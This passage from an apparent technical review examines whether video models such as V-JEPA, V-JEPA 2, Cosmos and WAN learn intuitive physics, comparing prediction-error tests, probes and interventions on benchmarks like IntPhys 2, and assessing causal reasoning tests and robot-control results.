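Other researchers have tested whether models that learned from video can tell possible events from impossible ones, but Tong and colleagues did not test their own models this way. The existing results bear on the general claim that models learn about the physical world from video, and only indirectly on the Meta-NYU model.

### How researchers measure surprise

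In a violation-of-expectation test, developmental psychologists show infants matched pairs of possible and impossible videos and time how long the infants look at each ending. In one video, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side. The second video starts the same way, but the ball never comes out. If infants look longer at the impossible ending, they probably expected the ball to reappear.

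For a video model, researchers use prediction error instead of looking time. The model receives some frames as context and predicts what comes next, and the software compares the prediction with the rest of the video. If z_t is the list of numbers that describes the real frames at moment t, and ẑ_t is the model's prediction of that list, then

surprise at moment t = ‖ẑ_t − z_t‖.

Researchers usually average this over the video. The model passes if the impossible video has the higher average, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

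Suppose the model's prediction error is 0.3 at each of 24 moments in the possible video. In the impossible video, it is 0.3 for 20 moments and 0.6 for the four in which the ball should be in view. The model passes because the impossible video has the higher average error, 0.35 compared with 0.30. But an ordinary video of a busy street might average 0.5, because much of it is hard to predict. A good score on matched pairs therefore doesn't mean that prediction error could be used to detect impossible events in general.

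### Predicting features or predicting pixels

The strongest early result came from Meta. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting abstract descriptions of the hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels. The encoder that produces these descriptions learns together with the part of the network that predicts them, so it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a windy day. LeCun, who proposed this kind of architecture in 2022, co-wrote the study.

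V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. On two harder collections, GRASP and InfLevel, it scored 66 and 62 percent. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in hidden pixels, did little better than networks with random weights. Two chatbots that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also did little better than those networks when the researchers asked them which of two videos was impossible. For every model, Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave the best score on each property, so the comparison is fair, but the scores are upper limits.

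The results for separate physical principles are more revealing than the averages. The researchers trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA on instructional videos and compared them with 20 untrained networks:

| Test | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Objects persist when hidden | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP | Unsupported objects fall | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
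| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel | Objects persist when hidden | 72.1% | 52.5% |

The untrained networks scored 58.4 percent, which suggests that low-level visual differences reveal some of the answers. V-JEPA showed no significant advantage on collisions or colour constancy in GRASP, on gravity in InfLevel, or on solidity in either. It did best when an object vanished or changed, and worst when the answer depended on exactly how objects met. Garrido and colleagues suspect that V-JEPA's frame rate was too low. This limit applies even more to the Meta-NYU model, which uses one frame a second.

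V-JEPA scored high on IntPhys after training on only 1,289 hours of video, and even 128 hours was enough for it to beat chance. The researchers conclude that a model can learn physical principles without any of the built-in knowledge of objects that some psychologists think infants have.

The case against predicting pixels is weaker, because VideoMAEv2 also differs from V-JEPA in its training data. *IntPhys 2*, a later Meta study by Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), reports a score of 85.4 percent on the original IntPhys for Cosmos, a video generator that works in the compressed format of an autoencoder. The newer V-JEPA 2 scored 87.2 percent, hardly more than Cosmos and well below the first V-JEPA.

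The Meta-NYU model falls between the two approaches. It generates frames, as Cosmos does, but in the semantic format of SigLIP 2. V-JEPA's results may not apply to it, because SigLIP 2 never learned what is predictable in video.

### A harder test

Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 because V-JEPA had scored close to the maximum on the original IntPhys. It contains 1,416 realistic videos made with Unreal Engine, a program for creating video games. The videos, each about 10 seconds long, test models on four principles: objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and don't pass through one another. In every scene something passes out of view, either behind another object or because the camera turns away.

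The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or goes straight. The two possible videos are the ones where the ball changes course at the obstacle or goes straight when there is no obstacle. A model that always predicts a change of course less accurately will get the pair without the obstacle right and the pair with it wrong, scoring 50 percent.

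| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Even these low figures overstate how well the models did. The researchers ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run on the main set. They ran each model only once on the held-out set, where V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 18. People had the harder task of rating each video without its partner, but their score is a majority vote of three raters, which removes some individual mistakes.

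The models may struggle partly because of limited memory. The predictive models typically handle only 16 to 32 frames at once. If those frames cover a short stretch of video, the model may have lost track of the object by the time it should reappear, but if they cover a long stretch, the motion becomes jerky. A failure on IntPhys 2 therefore doesn't show that a model has learned nothing about physics. The chatbots in the test date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show how well current chatbots would do.

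Networks that had never trained on video achieved a much higher score in 2026. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) ran each video frame through four encoders for still images. Each encoder turns a frame into a point in a high-dimensional space, so a video becomes a path through that space. The researchers measured how irregular the path was, for example how sharply it turned from one frame to the next, and took the more irregular video of each pair to be the impossible one. Each encoder alone scored between 58.8 and 61.7 percent on IntPhys 2, but the four together scored 93.3 percent, 3 points below people.

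That jump is hard to explain. According to Internò and colleagues, the combined method uses the answer of whichever encoder is most confident. If each of the four encoders were certain and correct on a fifth of the pairs and guessed on the rest, each would score 60 percent alone. If their certain cases were independent, the combined method would score about 80 percent. A score in the nineties is closer to the 97 percent or so that four independent encoders at 60 percent would get if a pair counted as solved whenever at least one of them was right. Another group needs to reproduce the result before anyone concludes that machines have caught up with people on this test.

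If the score holds up, it will raise doubts about the test. Internò and colleagues do not claim that their encoders represent physics. They note that a video traces the same path forwards and backwards, so their method could not distinguish a cup shattering from one reassembling itself. A method that cannot detect the direction of time could then come close to human scores on IntPhys 2 just by picking up irregular changes.

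### Whether more natural video would help

Infants learn that hidden objects persist from far less video than V-JEPA 2 used, so perhaps the models have been watching the wrong kind. Researchers at New York University tested this idea. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They then measured its surprise on IntPhys 2:

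| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional videos | 54% |
| VideoMAE | The children's head-camera video | 53% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and type of visual data may not be enough. Children also move, reach and push, and can compare their actions with what they see next. Su's team suggests adding records of movement to the video. The navigation data in the Meta-NYU study does this in a limited way.

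The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because every model scored close to 50 percent. A test that is too hard for all the models cannot show which training data is better. The head-camera videos also capture little of each child's experience, since each child wore the camera for about two hours a week, perhaps 2 percent of a toddler's waking time. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a few hundred hours of child's-eye video would be enough for this architecture.

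V-JEPA 2's 52 percent is also lower than the 57.5 percent that Bordes and colleagues reported for it on IntPhys 2. The gap between the two teams' results is larger than most of the differences between models, so a small lead on the benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### What raises prediction error

A low score could mean that a model knows no physics, or that prediction error is a poor way to find out what it knows. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested the measure itself. They made videos of a falling ball above either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. They then compared V-JEPA 2's average prediction error for the two endings:

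| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The model's error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything for it to land on. The context frames show a ball in free fall, and the model may simply have predicted that it would keep falling. V-JEPA 2 would have appeared to understand support if tested only with the opening, but not if tested only with the platform.

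The researchers also used separate scenes to set a fixed threshold, then classed every video above it as impossible. This method was right 53.9 percent of the time, giving possible and impossible videos equal weight. It wrongly classed about 69 percent of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform.

Other changes affected the error in ways unrelated to physics. In clips of objects interacting, replacing the video with a single repeated frame raised the average error, although a still picture breaks no physical law. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered it. In three models that predict the result of an action, the error rose when the researchers supplied the wrong action, which shows that the models use the action they are given. The error also rose, often by more, when an object changed colour.

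These experiments show why a test needs each event to appear in both a possible and an impossible setting. IntPhys 2 has that design, and V-JEPA 2's score on it is much closer to the 53.9 percent in this study than to the scores near 90 percent on the original IntPhys. The experiments use only one kind of falling-ball scene and a few colour changes, so surprise scores could still be useful elsewhere.

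### Reading a model's internal activity

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to train a probe, or simple classifier, on its internal activity while leaving the model unchanged. Researchers show the model many videos, record its activity, and tell the probe which videos were possible. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

P(impossible) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe then succeeds on new videos, the activity must contain some information that separates possible from impossible ones. Whether the model does anything with that information is a separate matter.

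Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2's activity for IntPhys 2 videos. The probes distinguished possible from impossible videos with 58 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. They identified which of four colour treatments a video had received with 98 percent accuracy, where chance is 25 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable as measures of knowledge, because a rotated colour palette is far easier to detect than a violation of physics. But the physics signal is evidently faint. On videos with their original colours, accuracy on the physics task fell to 55 percent, which the researchers could not clearly distinguish from the accuracy of simple pixel statistics.

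Two studies from June 2026 used probes to compare video generators with models like V-JEPA, and reached different conclusions.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) examined three generators that, like the Meta-NYU model, remove noise step by step. To find out what happens inside a generator for an existing video, they ran the process backwards. They started with the finished video and took 100 steps, each opposite to the direction in which the generator would have moved, until only noise was left. They recorded the network's activity along the way and trained linear probes on it.

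On IntPhys and InfLevel, where chance is 50 percent, probes on a generator called WAN were right about 81 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed videos that the generators receive as input did no better than chance, so the information must arise inside the generators. For a ball flying through the air, simple formulas applied to each generator's activity also recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly, and its starting speed nearly as well.

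The 10-point lead over V-JEPA 2 is less impressive than it looks because it is based on averages over all of each model's layers. In V-JEPA 2, physical information is almost absent from the first third of the layers. If probes score 50 percent in those layers and 90 percent in the rest, the average is only 77 percent. WAN reached 89 percent in its best layer, while an earlier Meta study found peaks of roughly 85 to 95 percent for V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys. These results suggest that generators encode about as much of this information as V-JEPA does, which is still a surprise for anyone who believed that only feature prediction could produce it. On IntPhys 2, Esmati and colleagues found no clear winner, with every model scoring between about 55 and 68 percent.

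Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared six models using three kinds of probe: a linear probe, a small neural network, and an attention probe, which can relate different moments of the video to one another. They tested the models on IntPhys 2 and on Minimal Video Pairs, a collection of near-identical videos with opposite answers.

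The scoring is stricter than usual. On IntPhys 2, a scene counts as correct only if both possible videos rank above both impossible ones. Only one of the six possible top pairs among the four videos is correct, so chance is about 17 percent. On Minimal Video Pairs, the probe must classify both videos correctly. Guessing succeeds at most 25 percent of the time, and less if the probe tends to give similar videos the same answer.

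| Probe | IntPhys 2 (chance about 17%) | Minimal Video Pairs (chance at most 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 31–51% | 36–50% |
| Small neural network | 35–54% | 65–88% |
| Attention | 48–74% | 83–95% |

The choice of probe changed the ranking as well as the scores. On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE came last of the six with a linear probe and first with an attention probe. The generator LTX-Video came second with a linear probe and last with an attention probe. On Minimal Video Pairs, LTX-Video fell from first to last with the same change of probe. This may largely explain why the two June studies disagree, since Esmati and colleagues used only linear probes, which favor generators. They also gave their version of LTX-Video 97 frames of each video, while Punzo and colleagues gave every model 16.

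A powerful probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it can also learn more of the task by itself. Punzo and colleagues checked for this by training attention probes on scrambled labels. Scores fell to between 8 and 20 percent, so the probes' capacity alone did not explain their success. The check does not rule out that the probes learned some regular side effect of how the impossible videos were made, because they were trained and tested on videos from the same collections.

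Another check, in which the researchers put the frames in random order, gives some reason to worry. V-JEPA's score on Minimal Video Pairs fell from 95 to 72 percent, still far above chance. On IntPhys 2, the attention probe for the newest model, V-JEPA 2.1, scored 61 percent with the frames in either order. Some of this success is legitimate, because a scrambled video can still reveal that an object has changed shape. But a probe that does equally well without the order of events is not relying on cause and effect. Scores fell much further when the probe received a single repeated frame, so the answers do depend on information from several moments.

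For V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2, the method of reading the model matters more than anything else:

| Method | Study | Accuracy (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Su and colleagues | 52% |
| Prediction error, best settings | Bordes and colleagues | 57.5% |
| Linear probe | Hristov and colleagues | 58% |
| Irregularity of the path | Internò and colleagues | 59.5% |
| Attention probe | Punzo and colleagues | 83% |

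The studies used different sizes of the model and different subsets of the videos, and some compared pairs while others judged single videos. The last figure comes from one training run and 204 test videos. Even so, those differences can't easily explain the gap of more than 20 points between the attention probe and everything else. V-JEPA 2's activity contains information about impossible events that its prediction error hardly reflects.

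### Whether the models use what they encode

A model may contain information that has no effect on its predictions. To find out whether the information has an effect, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and observe whether its predictions change.

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, followed physical information through V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 layer by layer. Probes could read an object's speed from the earliest layers. About a third of the way through the network, they could suddenly also read its direction of motion and tell whether a video was possible. At the same depth, the researchers found attention units that link patches close together in space and time. They suppressed these local links and trained probes on the result:

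| Suppressed links | Direction of motion (1 is perfect) | Possible or impossible | Naming objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in both, shorter range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Without links to nearby moments, the ability to spot impossible videos dropped almost to chance, while object recognition suffered little. This is causal evidence that the network needs this local processing to build up its information about motion and impossible events. However, the researchers studied only the encoder and still measured success with a probe. They did not test whether V-JEPA 2's predictions got worse.

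Joseph and colleagues also found little sign of a general-purpose physics engine, which would use a few quantities such as speed and direction in every judgment. The parts of the activity that encode direction hardly overlap with those that separate possible from impossible videos. Direction is also spread over 40 to 50 dimensions or more. When the researchers changed only one of them, the direction read out by a probe was still more than 80 degrees from its target. They had to change dozens together to bring the error below half a degree. They point out that in language models, changing one or a few dimensions is often enough to alter behaviour.

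The physical information peaks in the middle layers and weakens towards the output. V-JEPA 2's predictor works from the encoder's output, so it may not receive some of the information that probes can find in the middle layers. This would help explain why prediction error does so much worse than the best probes.

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports a more direct intervention. Alam trained a linear probe on the activity of a small VideoMAE, used the probe's weights as the direction for "impossible", and added a multiple of that direction to the activity. This could push the judgment to "impossible" or "possible" for every video in the test.

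This result is guaranteed, because adding α · w/‖w‖ to h raises w · h by α‖w‖, so a large enough α will always make the probe output "impossible". The test used the same probe that supplied the direction and did not involve any output of VideoMAE. Alam also found that the change had no effect when added after layer 5. The probe takes its input from layer 5, so later changes cannot affect it, and the finding does not support Alam's conclusion that the model's physics is located at or before that layer.

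Esmati and colleagues came closer to testing whether a generator uses physical information. They added noise to one layer at a time while the generator produced a video, then used probes to judge how plausible the finished video was. In WAN, noise did the most damage in the first nine of its 30 layers, while physical information was easiest to read around layer 22. The layers where a probe succeeds are therefore a poor guide to the layers that most affect the finished video. The test does not identify where the generator applies physical knowledge, because noise in the early layers may spoil the whole picture and not just its physics.

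None of these experiments shows that a model predicts what happens next using the information that probes find. A convincing test would be to change that information and check whether the model then predicts a different event, such as a ball passing through a wall.

### What generators draw

Esmati and colleagues claim in their study's subtitle that video generators "know more than they show". Their own experiments mainly test for that knowledge. As evidence that it does not fully show in generated videos, they cite earlier work in which generators failed to apply simple mechanics to situations outside their training data and instead imitated the closest training example.

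The LikePhys benchmark tests video generators without having them generate video. It contains 650 pairs of computer-generated videos, one of each pair breaking a physical law, and checks which of the two a generator assigns a higher likelihood. Internò and colleagues list average scores for twelve generators, ranging from 39 to 56 percent, where chance is 50. WAN's small version scored 52 percent, although probes on WAN had reached 81 percent on the older tests. On videos of a waving flag, eight of the twelve scored between 16 and 23 percent, so they consistently favoured the impossible version. As with the falling ball, something other than physics must have determined these scores.

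Likelihood and prediction error both add up everything in the video, including texture, lighting and camera movement. An impossible event may affect only a few patches for a few frames, so it can easily have little effect on the total. A probe is trained on labelled examples and can learn to ignore whatever is unrelated to the event. Drawing is the most demanding of the three, because the generator has to produce one specific future in full, and a mistake in one frame can spoil the frames after it. The same model could therefore do well with a probe, score near chance on surprise and draw a ball that sinks into the floor.

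A test called Physics-IQ measures the generated video directly. A generator is given three seconds of real video and continues it for five more, and the test compares where and when things move with what really happened. Internò and colleagues tested MAGI-1, a generator with 24 billion parameters, which scored an average of 50 out of 100. When they generated 16 continuations of each scene and picked the one closest to the real ending, the score rose to 73. The generator could often produce a much better continuation than its typical one.

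Choosing the continuation with the lowest V-JEPA 2 prediction error, without access to the real ending, raised the score to about 62. Prediction error can evidently help when the candidates share a beginning and differ only in what happens next, even though it fails as a general test for impossible events. Choosing by the irregularity of the path raised the score to 64.5. These figures should be read with some caution because the same paper lists identical values for three different generators on three of the four underlying measures, which looks like an error. Across the selection methods, higher scores also went with less movement in the chosen videos, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding needless motion.

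## Tests of causal reasoning and robot control

A model can learn to tell possible events from impossible ones just by watching video. To control a robot, it must also predict the effects of the robot's actions, and video alone may not be enough to learn to do that.

### What watching cannot settle

Suppose a model trains on 100 clips of a machine with a lever and a lamp:

| | Lamp lights | Lamp stays dark |
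|---|---|---|
| Lever moves | 45 | 5 |
| Lever stays still | 5 | 45 |

The model can learn from observation that the lamp lights in 90 percent of the clips in which the lever moves, or P(light | move) = 0.9. A robot that has to turn on the lamp needs P(light | do(move)), the probability that the lamp lights after an intervention, in which something outside the machine forces the lever to move.

If the lever switches on the lamp, both probabilities are 0.9. But a hidden timer could produce exactly the same clips. Suppose the timer is on half the time and moves the lever whenever it is on. It also lights the lamp 90 percent of the time when it is on, and the lamp lights 10 percent of the time when it is off. Forcing the lever has no effect on the timer, so

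P(light | do(move)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

A million more clips would not help, because both machines produce the same proportions. The clips do narrow the answer to between 45 and 95 percent. In the 50 clips where the lever moved anyway, forcing it would have changed nothing, and the lamp lit in 45 of them. In the other 50, the lamp might have lit every time or never if the lever had been forced.

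A counterfactual concerns one particular case. For example, if the lever moved and the lamp lit in a clip, would the lamp have stayed dark had the lever not moved? Even an experiment may not settle this. Suppose the lamp lights in 45 of 50 trials when an experimenter moves the lever, and in 5 of 50 when the lever is held still. If the lamp would have lit anyway in 5 of the 45 successful trials, the lever made the difference in 40 of them, or 89 percent. But moving the lever might sometimes keep the lamp dark when it would otherwise have lit. If that happened in all five failed trials, the lever made the difference in all 45 successes.

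Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proved a similar limit for robot learning. Yu constructed a family of environments in which a learner, even with unlimited observations, must do worse than the best policy in at least one of them. A single informative intervention can remove this disadvantage.

For example, suppose a lit lamp is worth 1 to a robot and the effort of pulling the lever subtracts 0.2. On the machine with a working lever, pulling is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and leaving it alone is worth 0.1. On the machine with the timer, pulling is worth 0.3 and leaving it alone is worth 0.5. A robot that has only watched the clips must treat both machines the same way, so it will do worse than it could on at least one of them.

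### What video can reveal about causes

Much video does show interventions, because people and machines in it act on things. Suppose 20 more clips show a visitor pulling the lever whenever they like, in effect running an experiment for the model. The lamp should light in about 18 of the clips if the lever controls it, and in about 10 if a timer does. With a timer, the lamp would light in 18 or more clips only about once in 5,000 such sets.

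This only works if the visitor's reasons for pulling are unrelated to the lamp. If the visitor pulls the lever after hearing the timer click, the clips are misleading again. Yu gives three standard conditions under which observations reveal the effects of actions. An action must have the same effect whether someone chooses it or forces it. Nothing hidden from the learner may influence both the choice of action and the outcome. The data must include every action of interest in every relevant situation.

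Recordings of people operating robots can violate the second condition. An operator might slow down whenever a glass feels loose in the gripper, which the camera cannot show. Drops would then be more common in recordings of slow movements, and a robot might learn that moving slowly causes them.

The order of events also helps rule out causes. If the lamp lights before the lever moves, the lever did not light it. But the Meta-NYU model receives one frame per second of ordinary video, so two events a tenth of a second apart will usually appear in the same frame. Seeing many machines and rooms helps too, because a link that persists across them is less likely to depend on one hidden timer.

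A system may also learn to run its own experiments by training on recordings. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) showed that models trained only on recorded data could learn strategies for finding causes and apply them once they could act. Explanations in the training data helped, but silent, uncaptioned video has none. The researchers add that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning, and that hidden common causes remain a problem for passive learners.

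### CausalVQA

One way to test causal reasoning is to ask questions about a video. Foss, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVQA*, wrote questions about clips of people playing basketball, climbing, cooking and repairing bicycles. The clips come from cameras the people wore and last 25 seconds on average. The team works at FAIR and includes Koustuv Sinha, a senior author of the March study.

Each multiple-choice question has five options and comes in two versions, with the wrong answers worded and ordered differently. The researchers removed about 39 percent of their draft questions because a language model could answer both versions without the video. In the final test, a model had to answer both versions correctly to earn credit, so random guessing would score 4 percent.

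| Question type | Subject | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What happened | 76.0% | 64.6% | 90.6% |
| Planning | Steps towards a goal, or reasons for an action | 68.8% | 53.9% | 84.0% |
| Hypothetical | What else could happen in the scene | 52.2% | 34.3% | 75.9% |
| Counterfactual | What could have happened if something had been different | 49.5% | 47.2% | 76.6% |
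| Anticipation | What will happen next | 45.2% | 37.0% | 83.5% |
| All | | 61.7% | 51.0% | 84.8% |

Gemini and GPT-4o both did better at describing events than at answering causal questions, and Gemini fell furthest behind people on anticipation. The frame rate may explain some of that gap, since both models received only 10 frames from each clip, or about one every two and a half seconds. One anticipation question is about which way a person will move next, and the answer depends on small movements of the hands and the camera. The researchers had also turned off Gemini's extended reasoning.

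The scoring also favours people. No person saw both versions of a question, and the human figures appear to count single answers. Models scored 10 to 12 percent lower when they had to get both versions right. The researchers dropped questions on which the most common human answer differed from the official one.

Some of the questions have little to do with causes. One that the researchers class as counterfactual asks whether another ball would be available if the player lost theirs. To answer it, a model only has to detect a second ball. A hypothetical question asks whether there is enough of an ingredient left for another drink. Foss and colleagues acknowledge that a strong model can answer some of the questions from a single frame.

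These scores date from June 2025, so they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Meta keeps the correct answers to the main test private, so developers can get a score only by submitting their models' answers to Meta's *Leaderboard*. This makes a model less likely to do well just because it saw the answers in training.

Newer tests examine causes more directly. For *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026), annotators wrote several types of questions, including some about interventions, and drew a diagram for each question showing which factors affect which. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a generator's video changes when its input changes. A generator that always shows a cup falling, even when the input includes a hand catching it, would fail this test however realistic the fall looks.

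### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Controlling a robot tests a model differently, because a wrong prediction about the robot's own action can make it drop something. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn mostly from watching and then control a robot after very little training with actions. The same model's prediction error barely distinguished possible from impossible events on IntPhys 2.

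In the first stage, the researchers used the original V-JEPA's method to train an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video. The training data included no record of actions.

In the second stage, the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained a new network of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that a person operated by remote control. They call this video unlabelled because they used no information about which task the robot was attempting or whether it succeeded. But they used the gripper's position, orientation and opening, sampled four times a second, and calculated each action from how these values changed between frames. The new network learned to predict the encoder's description of the next frame from earlier frames and actions.

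To use the model for planning, the researchers gave it a picture of the goal. The software then searched for the action a that minimised

E(a) = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

where z describes the current view, s is the state of the gripper, P is the predicted description of the view after the action, and z_goal describes the goal picture. The software tried 800 actions, drew new ones similar to the best, and repeated this for 10 rounds. The robot carried out the chosen action, the camera took a new picture, and the search started again. Each action took 16 seconds to plan and could move the gripper at most about 13 centimetres.

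The researchers ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded actions instead of predicting their results. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings, and the researchers trained it further on the full collection from which V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came. Each system had 10 attempts at each task in each laboratory. The average success rates were:

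| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box while holding it | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

In its announcement, *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025), Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 percent for picking up and placing new objects. It did not mention the 25 percent success rate for grasping a box, which requires the gripper to open to the right width. The robot did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, but the researchers had supplied more help for the longer task. They gave the robot pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position, and so did part of the planning. The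 numbers of trials are also small. With 7 successes in 10 attempts, for example, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent.

Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 million hours of video. They trained it further on the robot recordings and ran it in one of the laboratories. Cosmos reached the target position in 80 percent of attempts. It grasped the box in 20 percent, the same rate as V-JEPA 2 in that laboratory, but never grasped the cup. It also never picked up and placed either object, while V-JEPA 2 did so with the cup in 80 percent of attempts and with the box in 50 percent.

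Cosmos had trained on far more video, so the amount of video cannot explain V-JEPA 2's advantage. But the search tested only a tenth as many candidate actions for Cosmos, which still took four minutes to plan each action. With more candidates, Cosmos might have chosen better actions. The result shows that V-JEPA 2 was the more practical planner, but is weaker evidence that it predicted the effects of actions more accurately.

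V-JEPA 2 was also sensitive to camera position. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model could not determine which direction in the picture was forward for the arm. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked well.

These experiments show that 62 hours of recorded actions can be enough for simple handling tasks when a model has already learned from video. They do not show how much the video training contributed, because Octo and Cosmos differ from V-JEPA 2 in design as well as training. A comparison with a version of V-JEPA 2 whose encoder was trained only on still images would have been more informative.

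### Learning moves from video alone

*VideoWorld* (Ren, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn a skill from video alone. The researchers trained a 300-million-parameter model on unlabelled video of Go games and simulated robots. To play Go, the model generates the next picture of the board, and the new stone in that picture is its move. The researchers estimate that it reached the level of a 5-dan professional without searching ahead or being rewarded for winning. In simulated robot tasks, it performed nearly as well as models trained with the true actions. Compressing the visual changes over several steps into short codes was crucial to these results.

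Go is unusually well suited to learning by watching. The board shows almost everything that matters, so it has no equivalent of the hidden timer. A model that accurately predicts the next board in games between strong players will also choose strong moves, whether or not it can predict what would follow from a bad one. A robot in a kitchen, by contrast, has to deal with weight, friction and other properties that a picture may not show. In the robot tasks, a separate network had to translate the generated frames into commands, which it learned to do from recordings with known actions.

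### What video adds when the rest stays fixed

By late 2026, many robot systems combined video prediction and action generation in one network, called a world-action model. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared different starting points for such a model while keeping its design and later training the same. Each version then trained on demonstrations of LIBERO-Long, a set of 10 simulated household tasks. One version predicted the video before the actions, and another generated both together.

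| Starting point for the video network | Success, video first | Success, both together |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 20.0% | 27.2% |
| WAN, a general video generator | 68.4% | 62.2% |
| WAN after robot video and causal adaptation | 97.8% | 96.6% |

The first step, from random values to WAN, raised success by 48 points in one version and 35 in the other, which is good evidence that general video training helps a robot. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the training on demonstrations, 10,000 updates with 10 examples each, was too short to give a network of 5 billion parameters much chance to catch up when starting from random values. WAN also generates video from written descriptions, so it did not learn from uncaptioned video alone.

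The researchers next made two changes. They trained WAN on about 14,600 hours of video of robot and human activity, about half of it synthetic, without recorded actions. They also changed the attention so that predictions could draw only on the present and past, whereas the original WAN could use later parts of a clip too. Together, these changes raised success from 68.4 to 97.8 percent, but the researchers acknowledge that no experiment shows how much each contributed.

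To separate the effects of the new attention design and the robot video, the researchers would have needed to test each change without the other. The original WAN had to adjust to the new attention during the short training on demonstrations, while the adapted version had already done so. Some of the gain may therefore have come from extra training with the new attention rather than from the content of the robot video.

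The training seems to matter more than the predicted video. Another version of the network generated video and actions separately, so its actions could not depend on the future it predicted. It still succeeded 97.0 percent of the time. OpenVLA-OFT, an earlier system that goes directly from pictures and instructions to actions, had reached 94.5 percent. On LIBERO-Long, video training probably helps by improving the network's understanding of the current scene, and the robot gains little from predicting what comes next.

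### What demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations mostly show successful actions, so they contain little information about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. To get this information, Yu, Yuan and colleagues restored a simulator to moments from the demonstrations and tried other actions, such as stopping the arm, reversing it or opening the gripper. This produced 32,000 segments totalling 57 hours, compared with less than two hours of demonstrations.

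The researchers call this data counterfactual. The name is accurate because a simulator lets them replay exactly the same moment with a different action, which is impossible in the real world.

They then trained a model to predict the video that would follow an action. To test it, they took 16 actions from the same starting point and checked whether each prediction looked most like the outcome of the right action. Chance was 6 percent. A model trained only on demonstrations was right 21.1 percent of the time, and one trained on the alternative actions was right 71.3 percent. The first model had learned rather little about how different actions lead to different outcomes.

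This resembles the lever problem, but the comparison does not isolate the value of interventions, because the alternative actions supplied about 30 times as much data and were the same kinds used in the test. On ordinary demonstrations, the model trained only on alternative actions had about four times the error of one trained on both kinds of data.

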